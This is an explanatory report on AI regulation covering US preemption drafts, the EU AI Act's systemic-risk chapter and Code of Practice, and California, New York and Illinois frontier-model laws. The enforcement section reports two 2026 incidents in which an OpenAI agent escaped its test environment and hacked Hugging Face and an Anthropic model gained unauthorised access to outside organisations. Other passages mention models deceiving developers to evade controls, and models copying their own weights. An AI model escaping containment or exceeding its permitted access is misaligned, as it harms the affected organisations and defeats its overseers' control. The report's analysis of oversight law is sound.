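Congress could override state laws directly, to an extent that depends on the bill's wording. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would bar certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bar would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would probably leave in place Colorado's rules on how a lender uses a model, but it might override the state's documentation duties for developers. A Senate draft from September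 would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Both drafts would combine the override with federal duties on AI developers, and the House version focuses on catastrophic risk. Congress could thus strengthen the law on severe harm while weakening the states' power to regulate ordinary harm. If it removed the Texas duties, firms would no longer need the NIST defence against them.

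Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas act in June 2025, while Congress was considering an earlier proposal to ban state AI rules. He said in his signing statement that if federal law prohibited state enforcement, he would tell agencies to do what was necessary to protect the state's federal funding. The Senate removed the proposed ban nine days later, by 99 votes to 1.

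## How catastrophic risk entered the law

The laws described so far mostly govern how organisations use AI on borrowers, patients and employees. Since 2024 the EU, California, New York and Illinois have also passed rules for the companies that build the most capable models. These rules deal with severe risks, such as AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, that the HLEG's guidelines and NIST's original framework hardly covered.

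### The chapter the Commission didn't propose

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament added one later, as the European Parliament's research service notes. Sorting by use suits a credit-scoring model, whose use is known in advance, but a language model can become a credit scorer or a hacking tool depending on who uses it and how.

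In December 2022 the governments in the Council adopted a position that would have applied many of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. In June 2023 Parliament proposed requiring developers of "foundation models" to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Neither position had a separate level for catastrophic risk.

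People who disagreed about much else wanted the law to cover these models. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for this because of extreme risks. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies corporate power and present-day harms, published a statement with Timnit Gebru and dozens of others. They argued that an exemption would let large developers shift responsibility to their customers.

In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk, TIME magazine later reported. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, arguing that the risk lies in how people use a model. The developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had also lobbied for lighter rules. The December 2023 deal was a compromise that gave most providers documentation and copyright duties and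 placed further duties on those with the most capable models.

### Which models count

The further duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The definition of systemic risk, reproduced in the European Union's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, has three parts:

- The risk is specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities".
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
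- It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. Regulators can't easily measure this, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens falls just below the threshold, at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and one with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would exceed it. Training the bank's loan model, with twenty inputs and 100 passes through 100,000 old loans, would take about 10⁹ operations.

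Under the articles in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The provider can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of users.

The experts who drafted the EU's guidance on these duties assumed that they would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could cross the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. The threshold could also miss capable models if a developer learns to get the same capabilities from less computation. The Commission can change the number.

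Article 55 requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models and their hardware from intruders. The article doesn't mention loss of control, but Recital 110 refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves. The recital also mentions weapons, cyberattacks, bias, discrimination and privacy.

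### From identifying a risk to accepting it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

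That chapter specifies four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess:

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Weapons | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure |
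| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Say a company is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. For cyber offence, it would go through these steps:

1. It writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as criminals using the model to break into hospital systems.
2. It gathers outside evidence, such as records of past attacks, and tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
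3. It compares the result with risk tiers that it has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
4. It adds a safety margin, because the tests may have missed some of the model's abilities. If the limit is completing 50% of a set of simulated attacks and the model completes 45%, a ten-point margin would put it over.
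5. If the risk is unacceptable, the company holds back or restricts the model, adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

By the time it releases the model, the company also gives a report justifying its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.

The company still decides where to set the tiers, much as the bank judges its own remaining risk under Article 9. But the AI Office sees the reasoning, normally without redactions, and can challenge it. For the four specified risks, a signatory can't replace measurable tiers with a looser criterion. This requirement is hard to meet for loss of control, which nobody knows how to measure well. Microsoft signed the Code, but its public framework of February 2026 gives no ratings for loss of control, which seems to fall short of the requirement.

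Signatories also have to report serious incidents within days of learning that their model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying out its own weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

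### What happened to discrimination

Discrimination was on the list at first, but its status changed from draft to draft.

| Version of the Code | Status of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks to assess |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still a systemic risk, but the draft added a second list of risks to consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to the optional list |
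| Final text, July 2025 | An example to draw on when looking for further systemic risks |

The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the six risks in the first draft, and Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* describes the move to the optional list.

The argument was largely about the word "specific" in the definition of systemic risk. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique from a digital rights organisation, the drafters counted only risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities. On this reading, expert help with a pathogen qualifies but discrimination doesn't, because even the bank's twenty-input model can discriminate. The drafters added that other laws, including data protection law and the Act's rules for AI systems, were better suited to the excluded risks.

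CDT answered that those laws leave gaps. Suppose the bank builds a mortgage adviser on a general-purpose model that gives worse answers to people who write in a dialect. The bank can test for this, but it can't retrain the model, and the draft would have entitled the bank to little information about the training data. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it. If that holds generally, some discrimination grows with capability, even on the drafters' reading.

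The people who had negotiated the AI Act were angrier. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, that the change was "dangerous, undemocratic" and that the negotiators had never intended it. In their reading, a model's capabilities determine whether the rules apply, but its provider must then assess every kind of systemic risk, including discrimination. In *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups protested that the draft had also made it voluntary to assess risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

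The Act's text partly supports both sides. It says that a systemic risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which supports the drafters. The same sentence lists fundamental rights, and recital 110 names discrimination, which supports the negotiators. Under the drafters' reading, the words on rights would still apply to some risks, since mass manipulation can violate rights too, but they would cover much less.

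The final text requires signatories to consider non-discrimination and privacy when they look for systemic risks beyond the four, but a risk counts only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider could therefore consider discrimination, observe that small models also discriminate, and exclude it. Brando Benifei, Parliament's co-lead negotiator, was nevertheless fairly satisfied. He said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, while providers had won important concessions.

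### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, access models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems. Postponing the high-risk rules did not affect these powers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks, although they are not one of the four.

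The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than thirty providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with actual incidents.

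Two such incidents happened that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said in October, without naming companies, that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape.

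The law may not cover these incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, and some lawyers conclude that testing is exempt. But Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks that may stem from the "development" of a model, which suggests that the law covers some risks before release. The answer may depend largely on whether the model that escaped was a version of one already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the chapter doesn't cover the stage at which loss of control might first happen.

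Staffing is another weakness. The Code's drafters wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the projected staff numbers inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission also hasn't yet requested harmonised standards for these models.

### California, New York and Illinois

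California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts numbers on catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
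- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought most of it, including the definition of catastrophic risk, into line with California's law.

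| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above the same two thresholds |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
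| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company follows its published framework, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust.

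California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out many serious harms. Two cyberattacks that each cause $600 million in damage don't qualify, because neither reaches $1 billion. If ten lenders used the same model and rejected thousands of good applicants, that wouldn't qualify either, however much money the applicants lost. California's trigger for incident reporting is also narrower than the EU's. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk. Under either rule, a developer might not have to report an agent that hacked a company without hurting anyone.

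California's law covers models that a company uses only internally, which EU law doesn't clearly do. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to test for bias, protect personal data or explain an output to the person it affects. The "transparency" in SB 53's full title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, refers to publishing safety procedures and test results. A developer could comply with both laws even if its model recommended rejecting every loan applicant in group B, though other state and federal laws might still apply to the lender.

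### One Chinese document with both kinds of risk

Chinese officials, by contrast, addressed trustworthiness and catastrophic risk in one document. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee and its partners released in September 2025, lists risks and countermeasures. The risks include biased outputs, poor explainability, weak robustness and leaks of personal data, as well as people using AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI escaping human control. One of the framework's principles combines trustworthy use with preventing loss of control.

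The framework is guidance, not a statute, and it sets no numerical threshold like California's 50 people or the EU's 10²⁵ operations. It shows that one official document can cover both sets of risks, but not that a regulator could enforce rules on both together. The EU comes closest to trying this, with one Act that covers them in separate chapters.

### Whether safety agendas produced these laws

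The wording of recital 110 is the best evidence that they did. Its phrase about issues of control and human intent appears almost unchanged in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023, a month before the EU deal. Most of the recital's list of risks, from lower barriers to weapons to "self-replicating" models, follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days before the declaration. The list in the G7 code resembles voluntary commitments that seven American AI companies made at the White House in July 2023.

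The safety agenda's vocabulary reached EU law through companies and governments. The White House and G7 lists also included bias, which the Code's drafters later separated from safety.

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from the reporting duty in President Biden's order of October 2023. California legislators put the same number into SB 1047, a safety bill, and then into the less strict SB 53. The number is still in use, though the order is no longer in force.

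Some of the people involved came from safety research. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, led one of the groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, was first author of a 2023 paper proposing regulation of frontier models. But another chair, Marietje Schaake, is a former member of the European Parliament known for her work on technology and democracy. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047. Encode, a youth organisation that sponsored both Californian bills, started in 2020 as a campaign against replacing cash bail with risk-assessment algorithms like COMPAS.

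The duties also follow company practice. Anthropic published its first frontier safety framework in 2023, and SB 53 and the Code both require such a document. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it and other developers already did. This only partly supports the claim about safety agendas, because safety researchers helped invent these frameworks but companies wrote them, and a law that copies them is also one that companies can accept.

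The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is a rival explanation, but it accounts for only part of what happened. It surely made legislators pay attention, and it helps to explain why Parliament wrote rules for foundation models the following spring. But the Council agreed its text on general-purpose AI only six days after the release, and governments had negotiated that text for months. The popularity of a chatbot also doesn't explain why a recital mentions self-replication.

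Industry preference better explains what the laws lack. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill he signed a year later had neither requirement. If the companies had got their way, though, there would probably have been no law.

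Lobbying may also have affected which risks the EU's Code covers. Meyer (2025) reports in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that American companies had stepped up their campaign against parts of the Act before the third draft, and that Benifei suspected pressure from the Trump administration. A company might well prefer rules on pathogens, which it already tests for, to rules on discrimination, which could bring daily complaints about its product. But drafters who cared most about catastrophe, or who took the word "specific" literally, would have made the same change. The drafts alone can't show which of these reasons mattered most.
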